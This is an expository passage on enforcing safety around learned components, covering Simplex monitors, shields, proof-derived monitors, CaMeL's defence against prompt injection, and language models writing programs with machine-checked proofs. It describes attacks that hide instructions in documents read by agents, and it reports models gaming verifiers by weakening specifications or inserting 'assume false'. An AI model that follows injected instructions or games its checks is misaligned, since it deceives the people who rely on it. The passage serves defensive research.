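A benchmark in the 2025 competition uses small networks that classify sentences, for example by detecting whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A larger model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting lists. A verifier can prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a rewording the designers did not think of may lie outside the box, and the proof does not cover the larger model.

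Constraints can also be impossible to satisfy. At a gap of 9 metres, the car's limit is u ≤ −3, but the car can fall back at no more than 2 metres a second. The output layer would then produce a speed that the car cannot reach. CAffNet's proof assumes that a permitted output always exists. With several obstacles, a single output must avoid all of them, but the only way to avoid one may lead into another. ShardNet can detect the problem, because every piece is then empty, but Chung and Kousik note that the robot still needs a backup controller.

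A wrong plant model makes a constraint ineffective even if the network always satisfies it. The car's limit, for example, still depends on w never falling below −2. Zhao and colleagues warn that CAffNet's guarantee does not ensure that the system model is accurate or the list of constraints complete. Their proof for CAffNet-Lite also assumes that the controller responds continuously, but a computer updates its commands at intervals (every hundredth of a second in their simulation).

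Finally, the proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the addition is done first and 1 if the subtraction is done first. Processors may add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited rounding errors to find misclassified images in regions that a verifier had marked as safe.

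VNN-COMP ran into the same problem in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. Because tiny errors were tolerated, a counterexample that narrowly failed to violate the property could count as valid, and other tools' correct proofs were then marked wrong. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to violate the property with no error tolerance, in a fixed software environment, to refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on details of the computation.

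Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, include rounding errors in their bounds. Output layers can allow for these errors with a safety margin. The rounding error in x − 12 is around a millionth of a metre, so lowering the car's limit by a millimetre is more than enough. A margin is more important for CAffNet because its corrected outputs lie exactly on the boundary of a constraint, where even a tiny error can violate it. The CAffNet study reports zero violations to only four decimal places.

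## Enclosing a learned component in software that enforces the specification

A constraint layer protects only the network it is built into. Engineers can instead leave the learned component unverified and put a small verified program between its output and the world. The specification then holds whatever the learned component does, even if someone retrains or replaces it.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change items, and they set a timer. When the program finishes, a single pass through the list checks whether it is in order. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, and the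 proof of this would still hold if a person did the fast sorting.

### The Simplex architecture

A single command to a car or an aircraft is harder to check than a sorted list, because it may be impossible to tell whether the command is the right one. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed, uses an easier check: whether a simple, verified backup controller could still keep the system safe after the command.

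Suppose the car's backup controller always falls back at 2 metres a second, which keeps any gap of at least 10 metres safe. These gaps form the controller's recoverable region. A monitor accepts the network's closing speed u if the next gap is guaranteed to stay in this region, which again means u ≤ x − 12. Otherwise, the monitor gives control to the backup. At a gap of 15 metres, the monitor accepts a closing speed of 2 metres a second but rejects 4.5.

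The proof covers the backup, its region and the monitor's check, but not the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to do the network's job. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older control laws of the 747. While the main controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within conditions the secondary one can handle.

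*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applied the design to a neural network steering a simulated rover around obstacles, with a backup controller that brakes. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres a second, the nearest obstacle must be at least 0.41 metres away: 0.2 metres for stopping, a safety distance of 0.2 metres, and a centimetre for blind spots. The backup had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs. While it was in control, the software kept training the network, penalising commands that the monitor would reject. After this training, the network issued such a command in 8 of 1,000 test runs without the backup, down from 100, and reached the target in 970, up from 865.

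The network must not be able to corrupt or delay the software that guards it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits one chip into two isolated virtual machines. The example system uses a motor to keep an upside-down pendulum balanced. The network runs under Linux, while the monitor and backup controller run under a small real-time operating system that alone has access to the sensors and motor. If the network misses a deadline, the monitor switches to the backup. The monitor's safety calculation takes less than half a microsecond, whereas a round trip to the network can take almost the full 4 milliseconds between commands.

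This monitor checks the pendulum's present state but not the state the next command will lead to, so one bad command could in principle put the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts. Nesti and colleagues did not add a check that predicts the next state, because time was tight and the problem never arose in their tests. The case for the pendulum's safety therefore depends partly on those tests.

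Even with a prediction, the recoverable region is only as good as the model behind it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured the difference on a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Computing the region took about 100 minutes for each backup controller. The researchers then reversed the main controller's steering commands at times, so that the backup had to step in. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. A more detailed simulation and the real robot, both on circular paths, gave different results:

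| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Largest deviation, detailed simulation | Largest deviation, real robot | Interventions on the robot | Violations on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The equations leave out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. Predicting further ahead compensates for them, but the backup then intervenes earlier and the main controller has less freedom. The researchers found a sufficient margin by trial, so the result in the last row comes from testing and does not follow from the proof. With a prediction of 0.6 seconds, the robot also completed three runs on an urban track while controlled by a neural network. It stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the backup intervened about once per run. The monitor's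 decisions took 0.03 milliseconds on average, out of the 50 available.

### Shields

When a Simplex monitor rejects a command, the backup takes over completely. At a gap of 15 metres, if the network proposes 4.5, the backup commands −2, although 3 would have been safe. A shield changes only the rejected command. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning, where an agent would otherwise have to try dangerous actions to learn that they are dangerous.

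Engineers supply a safety specification in temporal logic and a finite abstraction of the environment. The synthesis algorithm for safety properties uses these to compute the permitted actions in each state, such as those satisfying u ≤ x − 12 for the car. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, here from −2 to 3, or check the agent's choice afterward and replace it if it isn't permitted, for example 4.5 with 3.

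A shield does the same arithmetic as the car's output layer, but it can also have a memory. To enforce "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", it counts the seconds since the valve opened. If the abstraction covers everything the environment can do, the proof guarantees that no sequence of actions violates the specification, during or after training. The shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation, so it interferes as little as possible.

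The abstraction can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, so it can be much smaller than a full model of the agent's task. But storing the permitted actions for every state still takes too much time and memory in large environments. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways around this. One, used by Giacobbe and colleagues to enforce 43 safety properties in 31 Atari games, looks only a limited number of steps ahead. The other analyses the next few decisions while the system runs, but it isn't guaranteed to finish in time, so it suits only systems that can safely wait. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the problem into connected parts and computes their shields in parallel.

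An agent that trains behind such protection may never learn to avoid danger itself. Phan and colleagues trained controllers for an upside-down pendulum in two ways. In one, a safe action replaced each rejected action, and the controller learned only from the replacement. When tested without protection, these controllers issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs. In the other, the rejected action went into the training data with a large penalty, and the controllers issued no such command in any run. However, Fulton and colleagues found that penalties lowered performance in the video game Road Runner and didn't steer the agent away from unsafe states. The results may differ because the game agent learned from images and the pendulum controllers from a few exact measurements. Neither training method proves that the agent is safe, so the protection has to stay in place after training.

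### Shields that allow some risk

When outcomes are partly random, a shield that blocks every action that could cause harm may block nearly everything. Probabilistic shields therefore allow a little risk. They usually compare each action's risk with that of the safest available action and block the action if its risk is higher by more than a set tolerance.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that this design does not guarantee any overall level of safety, because small risks add up over many steps. Such shields can still help a lot in practice. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in which an agent crosses a slippery grid next to lava. With tolerances of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agent had only a few accidents during training, while an unshielded agent kept having them throughout.

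Heck and colleagues also proved that no shield of the kind they define can keep the overall risk within a limit without interfering with some safe policy. For example, a coin toss might send an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one, where the risk of death must be at most 50%. A policy that takes the fatal door only in the first room meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the second. But a shield that permits both fatal doors also permits a policy that always dies, so it must block one of them and interfere with a safe policy. The shield can't avoid this because the limit also depends on what the agent would have done in the other room, which the shield doesn't observe.

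They suggest building a safe shield gradually from recorded decisions, adding permissions as long as the total risk stays within the limit. In the example, this method would permit one of the fatal doors and then stop. In their experiments, shields built this way were much less restrictive than other safe shields, but building them may require large logs of decisions.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe ones. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because their agent has to provide more information. It starts with a risk budget, here 50%, and before each step it must declare a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current budget. Before the coin toss, the agent can assign 100%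 to the first room and 0% to the second, which commits it to taking the safe door in the second.

The same shield can work with probabilities estimated from data. As in DARSY, engineers compute a range for each probability from sampled transitions, and the shield assumes the least favourable values. If the chance of entering the first room is between 45% and 55%, the agent can no longer assign that room a risk of 100%, because the average risk could then be 55%. It can assign at most about 91%, which is then the highest probability with which it may take the fatal door in that room. More data narrow the range, so the shield restricts the agent less.

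The guarantee is weaker than an ordinary shield's because it allows failures up to the limit, and because the ranges, and therefore the guarantee, have a chance of up to β of being wrong. The shield also exists only if the safest policy meets the limit under the worst values in those ranges. For a system that runs forever, this condition again raises the problem of faults too rare to find, so engineers need another source of information about which transitions are impossible.

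### Monitors derived from a proof

The robot's monitor used a model that left out wheel slip, and nothing in the design would have reported the mismatch. Monitors derived from a proof also check whether the real system still behaves like the model.

Fulton and colleagues give the example of a car at position x with speed v approaching a stop sign at m. It can brake at rate b or accelerate at rate A, and it reconsiders every T seconds. The proof shows that the car can always brake in time if it accelerates only when

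2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(AT² + 2Tv).

This condition ensures that the car can accelerate for T seconds and still stop before the sign. If the car is travelling at 10 metres a second, with A = 2, b = 5 and T = 0.5, the sign must be at least 17.35 metres away. The car covers 5.25 metres during half a second of acceleration, reaches 11 metres a second, and then needs 12.1 metres to stop. A monitor can check the condition at each step and let a learning agent accelerate only when it holds.

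ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, automatically derives such conditions from a proved model, along with a condition for checking whether the system then behaves as the model predicts. If the car brakes from 10 metres a second, the model predicts a speed of 7.5 after half a second. The safety theorem applies to the real car as long as the measurements fit the model. If the measured speed is 9, the car is braking at only 2 metres per second squared, perhaps because of ice, and the theorem no longer applies.

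By then the car may be unable to stop before the sign. Suppose the sign was 17 metres away when the car began to brake. After half a second, 12.25 metres remain, but the car is travelling at 9 metres per second and needs 20.25 metres to stop if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Engineers can reduce this danger by assuming weaker brakes in the model, but this makes the car drive more cautiously on dry roads too.

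In justified speculative control, which Nathan Fulton and Platzer introduced in 2018, the agent may take only the proved actions while observations fit the model. When observations don't fit, it may also try other actions, because the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the proved ones. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the agent can learn to return to states the model covers. This makes unsafe behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out. Fulton and colleagues later wrote that the approach seems to work when mismatches with the model are small and occasional. They would prefer the system to work out why its prediction failed, build a corrected model and construct a new proved controller, but they have tried this only in exploratory experiments.

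Monitors can also be useful when they cannot intervene. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris, with 20 formal requirements. Run-time monitors detected faults that the researchers had introduced deliberately. Tests on physical hardware exposed limitations in requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

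### Language-model agents and injected instructions

The same design can enclose a language model that acts as an agent by calling tools such as e-mail, calendars or payment systems. Such agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because the model receives the user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text. An attacker can hide an instruction in a document, and the model may follow it. Developers have trained models to resist these instructions and built filters to detect them. But in 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

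CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, protects an agent without relying on the model to resist prompt injection. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to split the agent's work between two models. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the report he wanted, and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes.

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the documents. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the address and the report's name, fetches the report and sends it.
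2. A quarantined model reads the notes and fills in the address and the name. It cannot call any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it, and passes these labels on to anything computed from the value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. If the call would break the policy, it blocks the call or asks the user.

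An instruction hidden in the notes cannot add a step, because the program was complete before the notes were opened. It can still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, so the design needs labels as well as two models. If the policy allows the report to go only to people who already have access to it, the interpreter blocks the e-mail. This protection holds for any injected text, provided the interpreter, labels and policy are correct.

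The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel booking. AgentDojo combines these tasks with attackers' goals to form 629 security tests. Ordinary code inspects the final state of the simulated accounts to check whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection, and used nearly three times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process).

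The loss on a task depends on how much of the plan the user's request determines. If the user says "do whatever this e-mail asks", the privileged model cannot write the program, because it must not see the e-mail. Information can also leak in ways that the labels don't capture. For example, a program that repeats a visible action a secret number of times reveals the number, and the interpreter needs stricter rules to prevent this. If the policy requires approval too often, users may start to approve everything.

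Later systems tried to reduce these drawbacks. FIDES, which Manuel Costa and colleagues at Microsoft presented in 2025, keeps a single planning model but hides untrusted content from it behind variables, and tracks the secrecy and trustworthiness of data. In 2026 Hanna Foerster and colleagues extended the two-model design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner writes every possible branch of the plan before the agent looks at the screen. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading unprotected models. An attacker still couldn't add actions, but could alter the screen's contents so that the agent took the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

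### Grammar- and type-constrained decoding

CaMeL's quarantined model has to return an address in a fixed format. Constrained decoding can guarantee such a format. A language model produces text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The decoder removes every token that would make a valid output impossible and picks from the rest. This works like a shield that gives the agent a list of permitted actions, with the format's grammar as the specification.

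Suppose the output must have the form {"gap": number}. After the colon, the decoder allows digits and blocks words such as "about". Once the model has written 14, the decoder allows another digit, a decimal point or the closing brace. Any output that ends normally has the right form, whatever the model's weights, although a length limit can still cut it off.

A program can be grammatical and still fail to compile, for example if it adds a number to a list. In 2025 Niels Mündler and colleagues built a decoder that also enforces the typing rules of a simplified version of TypeScript. It allows a token only if some completion of the program would have correct types. In their experiments, this reduced compilation errors by more than half, while enforcing grammar alone reduced them by less than a tenth. The programs also passed functional tests more often, but many still failed.

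An output can have the required form and still be false, such as {"gap": 14} when the true gap is 12 metres. The constraint can also cause an error, because a model that would otherwise output "the image is too dark" has to produce a number if the grammar allows nothing else. Designers can avoid the forced number by adding "unknown" as a permitted value.

### What the enforcer needs to know and be able to do

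All these designs assume that the enforcer can observe what matters for safety. Phan and colleagues assume that it can access the full state, and note that reconstructing the state from past observations is prone to error. For Road Runner, Fulton and colleagues located the car and the coyote by comparing the image with stored templates. This works in a game whose objects always look the same, but on a road the shield would depend on a network to locate objects, and nobody can fully specify such a network. An agent's interpreter similarly depends on correct labels. If someone marks a confidential file as public, the interpreter will let the agent send it to anyone.

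The monitor must also have a safe alternative to fall back on. An artificial pancreas, another of Phan and colleagues' test cases, can give a patient insulin but cannot take it back, and its most cautious action is to switch off the pump. The monitor must therefore reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it, using a model of how the patient's blood sugar will respond. Software agents can usually refuse to act, but stopping halfway through a bank transfer or a server change may do more harm than finishing.

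Finally, engineers must be able to express the property as a check on actions. They can do this for "send this file only to people who may read it" but not for "give the user an accurate summary". If an injected sentence makes the quarantined model misreport an invoice, and the agent only shows the result to the user, CaMeL has no forbidden tool call to block. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) addresses a similar problem with AI agents that propose changes to cloud infrastructure. Its gate lets a change through only after a collective approval procedure. The gate can strictly enforce this procedure, but an approved change is sensible only with some probability, which depends on how well engineers have calibrated the system.

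## Language models that write programs with their proofs

A shield or an agent's interpreter has to check every action for as long as the system runs. When a language model's output is a program, engineers can check it once, before anyone runs it. The model writes the program together with a proof that it meets a specification, and developers use the program only if a separate proof checker accepts the proof. The model can make any number of mistakes, because the checker rejects drafts whose proofs fail.

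### What checks the proof

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a finished proof spells out every logical step, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that versions of Lean's kernel exist in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The kernel can also check proofs that are far too long for people to check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from Claude, the company's language model. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, and the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and confirmed the proof a day after the announcement.

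Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications, and Verus, which adds specifications to Rust, require less detail. The author supplies the code, the loop invariants and an occasional hint. The tool translates each proof obligation into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would make the obligation false. If the solver establishes that no such values exist, the obligation holds. This saves a lot of writing, but the trusted base then includes the solver and the translation into formulas, which makes it much larger than Lean's kernel.

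In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

### One program in three attempts

Imagine that an engineer wants a program that finds the smallest gap in a list of recorded gaps. The specification has three parts: the list must not be empty, the result m must be no larger than any gap in the list, and m must itself be in the list. A language model's first attempt in Dafny might look like this:

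```
method Smallest(gaps: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |gaps| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |gaps| ==> m <= gaps[k]
  ensures m in gaps
{
  m := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |gaps|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |gaps|
  {
    if gaps[i] < m { m := gaps[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The engineer wrote the precondition, which begins with "requires", and the postconditions, which begin with "ensures". The model wrote the rest. The expression |gaps| is the length of the list.

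Dafny rejects this attempt. After the loop, it can assume only that the invariant holds and the guard is false, which together mean that i has reached the end of the list. Neither fact constrains m, so Dafny cannot prove either postcondition. The error messages point to the two unproved lines without showing whether the code is wrong, the invariant is too weak, or, as here, both.

The model reads the messages and adds two invariants:

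```
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> m <= gaps[k]
    invariant m in gaps
```

Now the postconditions follow from the invariants, but Dafny reports that "m in gaps" may be false when the loop starts. This is a real fault in the program, which returns 0 for gaps of 30, 23 and 16 metres because no gap is below 0. In the third attempt, the model replaces "m := 0" with "m := gaps[0]", and Dafny accepts the program for every non-empty list.

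The loop doesn't protect against mistakes in the engineer's requirements, only against the model's mistakes. If the engineer had forgotten to require that m be in the list, a program that starts with m := 0 could have passed, since 0 is no larger than any of these gaps.

A model can also pass the checker without solving the problem. It might weaken a postcondition, or insert "assume false", which makes Dafny treat a contradiction as true, so that anything can be proved. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports various cheating strategies of this sort in its experiments. Its software lets the model fill only marked holes in a fixed file and searches the text for known bypasses before running the verifier.

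In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) let the model return a whole file instead. Their system checks that the file keeps all the original preconditions and postconditions, and rejects it if it contains commands such as "assume". Another language model then looks for subtler ways around the specification, such as redefining one of its terms so that it is always true, so the guarantee partly depends on a language model's judgement. Engineers can avoid this dependence by keeping every definition that the specification uses in a file that the model cannot edit.

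### Why nobody needs a model of the language model

The proof is about the program's text, so it holds no matter who or what wrote the program. Engineers therefore don't need to know how the language model works, what data it learned from or how often it makes mistakes. Its error rate affects how long they wait and what they pay, but not whether an accepted program is correct. A proof about the car's controller would still depend on the range of w.

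Developers can also let the model try as often as they like. A valid proof remains valid however many failed attempts came before it, whereas a Seldonian safety test becomes weaker with repeated use. But if the proof checker has a bug, a model that tries thousands of variations might by chance find one that exploits it.

### Code and proof together, or code first

In the example, the model wrote a complete draft and repaired it, instead of proving each small step as in Dijkstra's method. But it could change the code when a proof failed, which someone verifying a finished program usually can't do.

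Bursuc and colleagues call this task vericoding. The model receives a formal specification and must write both the code and its proof. The name contrasts with "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from an informal description without a proof. Their models could change the implementation between attempts to make the proof easier, for instance by replacing a clever loop with a plain one whose invariant is easier to state.

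Other benchmarks separate writing the program from proving it correct. DafnyBench tests ordinary verification after the fact by giving the model working programs and having it restore the invariants and hints that the benchmark's developers removed. In CLEVER and VERINA, two collections of Lean problems, the model must also write the specification from an English description, and it must finish the implementation before it begins the proof.

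### Results on small programs

The vericoding benchmark of September 2025 contains 12,504 specifications, about half of them new. Bursuc and colleagues ran their experiments on the 10,868 that passed quality checks. They used off-the-shelf language models and mostly allowed five attempts per task.

| Language | Specifications | Left after quality checks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 82% |
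| Verus | 2,334 | 2,166 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 6,368 | 27% |

These figures reflect differences in the tasks as well as the languages. Lean is harder to write because the writer must supply proof steps that an SMT solver would find in Dafny. But 4,006 of the Lean tasks also come from a collection with no counterpart in the other two languages, and some of those require several functions and a proof that they work together. Adding an English description of the task did not significantly change the results.

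Lean was much less of an obstacle once models could work as agents. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) first repeated the original procedure on 423 of the Lean specifications with newer models. Without extended reasoning, the closed American models did about as well as their predecessors. Yao then put the models in a loop where they could also search mathlib, Lean's large library of proved mathematics. With up to 50 calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0%. The 423 tasks are a selection, so this result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 27%, but it suggests that much of the earlier failure came from the procedure rather than the models' limits.

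Yao also tried splitting the work among several subagents and continuing from the most promising ones. This solved a wider range of moderately difficult tasks at a lower cost. On the hardest tasks, a single agent working without interruption did better.

CLEVER, published in 2025, tested agents as well as single answers, and the best method took only one of the 161 problems from the English description to a proved program. One reason for the low score is that the model's specification had to be provably equivalent to a hidden reference version, which is a separate skill from proving code. This result also predates agents like Yao's.

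Competition problems are harder than most of these tasks. Breen and colleagues translated 250 of them into Dafny and gave their agent, AxDafny, up to 20 attempts at each.

| Difficulty | Problems | Solved by GPT-5.5 in one attempt | Solved by AxDafny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 13 | 75 |
| Medium | 100 | 14 | 52 |
| Hard | 50 | 2 | 14 |
| All | 250 | 29 (11.6%) | 141 (56.4%) |

If every problem had the same 11.6% chance of success at each attempt, 20 independent attempts would solve about 91% of them. The agent actually solved 56.4%, so retrying helps a lot, but many of the problems were too hard for it. On DafnyBench, where the code already exists, AxDafny reached 92.7%. That task was already nearly solved, since Bursuc and colleagues had reported 96% for pure Dafny verification in 2025, up from 68% a year before.

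Breen and colleagues then translated the verified easy and medium programs into Python and ran them on the competition's tests. Of 127 programs, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time, 6 ran out of memory, and none gave a wrong answer. This is expected when specifications cover only the result, like the one for the slow division program, because an agent that needs a proof has a reason to choose the simplest algorithm, even if it is very slow. Part of the delay comes from how Dafny's sets and maps run in Python, so the tests somewhat exaggerate how slow the algorithms are.

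### Programs made of many parts

Most of these tasks require a single function, whereas real software consists of thousands that call each other. In 2025 Xu and colleagues built DafnyComp, a benchmark of 300 programs that each combine several functions. Models that did well on single functions did far worse here. The models had to write each function's specification, and a specification that is strong enough to verify one function may be too weak to verify the function that calls it. For example, a caller that relies on a list being in ascending order can't be verified if the sorting function's specification guarantees only that the list contains the same items.

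Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a larger project in which the parts did fit together. Theorem, a company that specialises in software verification, had AI models translate all 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on program proofs, from Rocq into Lean. Each translation needed a proof that it meant the same as the original. Nobody had to write 1,276 specifications, because for a translation "correct" has a general definition. A tool called rocq-dove derived the required theorem from each original statement, and the rest went as follows:

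1. The AI agent translated the statement into Lean.
2. Another tool converted the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions were in the same language.
3. The agent proved in Rocq that the original and the converted version were equivalent.
4. A grader checked the proof, made sure that it proved the required theorem, and looked for unsupported assumptions. If anything failed, the agent tried again.

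Under the usual mathematical notion of equivalence, all true statements are equivalent, so a model could have translated "my compiler is correct" as "true". rocq-dove therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond.

More than 90% of the statements build on earlier ones, and one depends on 61. When an agent had to translate a statement and all its dependencies at once, the number of successes fell to about a third with each additional dependency, and no agent succeeded with more than nine. Theorem solved this with a method close to classical refinement. It gave the agent dependencies that were already translated and verified, so the agent had to handle only the new statement.

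In this way the agents completed 1,237 statements (97%) without help. Of the other 39, six were very difficult and held up the rest. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the remaining 33. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 years of work. Even if the company's own estimate is several times too high, the saving is large. The equivalence proofs run to about 215,000 lines for 25,000 lines of Lean, so much writing that the project would once have been impractical.

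The difference from DafnyComp is probably due to where the specifications came from. In lf-lean, a tool generated them from the original text, and they fitted together because the original did. A program that does something new has no original to match. Theorem replies that many new features are mostly transformations of existing ones, so little would be left to specify, but lf-lean can't test this claim because it translated an existing textbook.

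Less uniform projects have needed more guidance. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert to manage the project. Metz's *Cyber Defence* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and start-ups such as Axiom, Logical Intelligence and &Truth now hope to verify the world's software with Lean. Someone has to specify how an application should behave before any of them can verify it.

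### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Many open-source projects already have something close to a specification: their fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used libraries. The tests find many bugs, but they can't cover every input. At a million tests a second, trying every eight-byte input would take more than 580,000 years.

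Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a joint project with Theorem that turned fuzz tests into theorems. Each theorem covers every input up to a fixed size, whereas a fuzz test checks only the inputs it tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 test programs from 123 libraries, Claude proved that any input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code). The work took a few weeks.

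The proofs are about compiled programs, which consist of instructions for a RISC-V processor. They therefore don't require trust in the compiler, whereas the engineers of the Paris Métro software had to trust both a translator and a compiler. Each program was also static, so it contained all the library code it used. Proofs about source code can miss faults in such supporting code. For example, the blogger kirancodes fuzzed a verified compression program and found a memory error in the Lean runtime that it ran on (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). The RISC-V proofs still rely on mathematical models of the processor and of the Linux operating system.

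Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical proof has about 600,000, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"). That is too much for people to review by hand, but they don't need to because the kernel checks the proofs. They still need to review the theorems, the models of the processor and Linux, and the other trusted components.

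A proof can't succeed where the theorem is false, so the attempts also exposed bugs, hundreds of them by РБК-Украина's count. The examples include:

- a counter that could drop below its minimum and cause a decompression program to write outside its memory;
- a fault in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of working memory;
- a read outside the permitted memory that depends on the order of operations on open files;
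- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files;
- a logic error that allowed a program to get round a restriction on loading files.

Years of fuzzing had missed the image decoder's fault because fuzz tests work best with small inputs that run quickly.

The guarantee covers only the chosen entry points to the library. The programs run in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, while many real applications run several threads. Most people use these libraries on phones and computers with other kinds of processor, for which a compiler produces different instructions that the proofs don't cover. The theorem rules out crashes but not wrong results, so a decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it.

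This project is mostly verification after the fact, because people had written the libraries long before. It is constructive only where Claude found a bug, patched the code and proved the patched version, so that the failed proof determined what the new code had to do. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications Claude could not prove, and the trusted components that were not yet public. It has invited others to check them.

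### Turning a trained network into verified code

In the methods described so far, a language model writes ordinary code, and engineers can discard the model once the code passes verification. A network that steers a car or reads an X-ray is different because the network itself does the job. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed replacing such networks with verified code. Engineers would train a network, use automated tools to work out which algorithm it had learned, and have an AI system rewrite that algorithm as conventional code with a proof. Tegmark compares this to Galileo, whose brain had learned to predict where a thrown ball would land long before he could write down the equation of its path.

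Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tried the extraction step in 2024 with a method called MIPS. They used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. To add two binary numbers, for example, the network reads one digit of each number at a time, working from the right, and has to store only whether there is a carry. There are two possible carries and four possible pairs of digits, so a table with eight rows describes the whole algorithm. However, a trained network stores the carry as an arbitrary-looking combination of decimals rather than as a 0 or 1.

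MIPS looks for a regular pattern in these hidden states and replaces the states with whole numbers or bits. It then lists which state follows which and searches for a simple formula that reproduces the list. For addition, the new carry is 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1, and the output digit is 1 when an odd number of them are. MIPS writes the result as a Python program.

MIPS found correct programs for 32 of 62 small algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs directly, solved 30. Only 19 tasks were solved by both methods, so together they solved 43. The MIPS result shows that extraction can work without learning from human-written code. But these tasks need only a few lines of code, and the networks were tiny compared with image recognisers, which have millions of weights. Michaud and colleagues also tested the programs but did not prove them correct.

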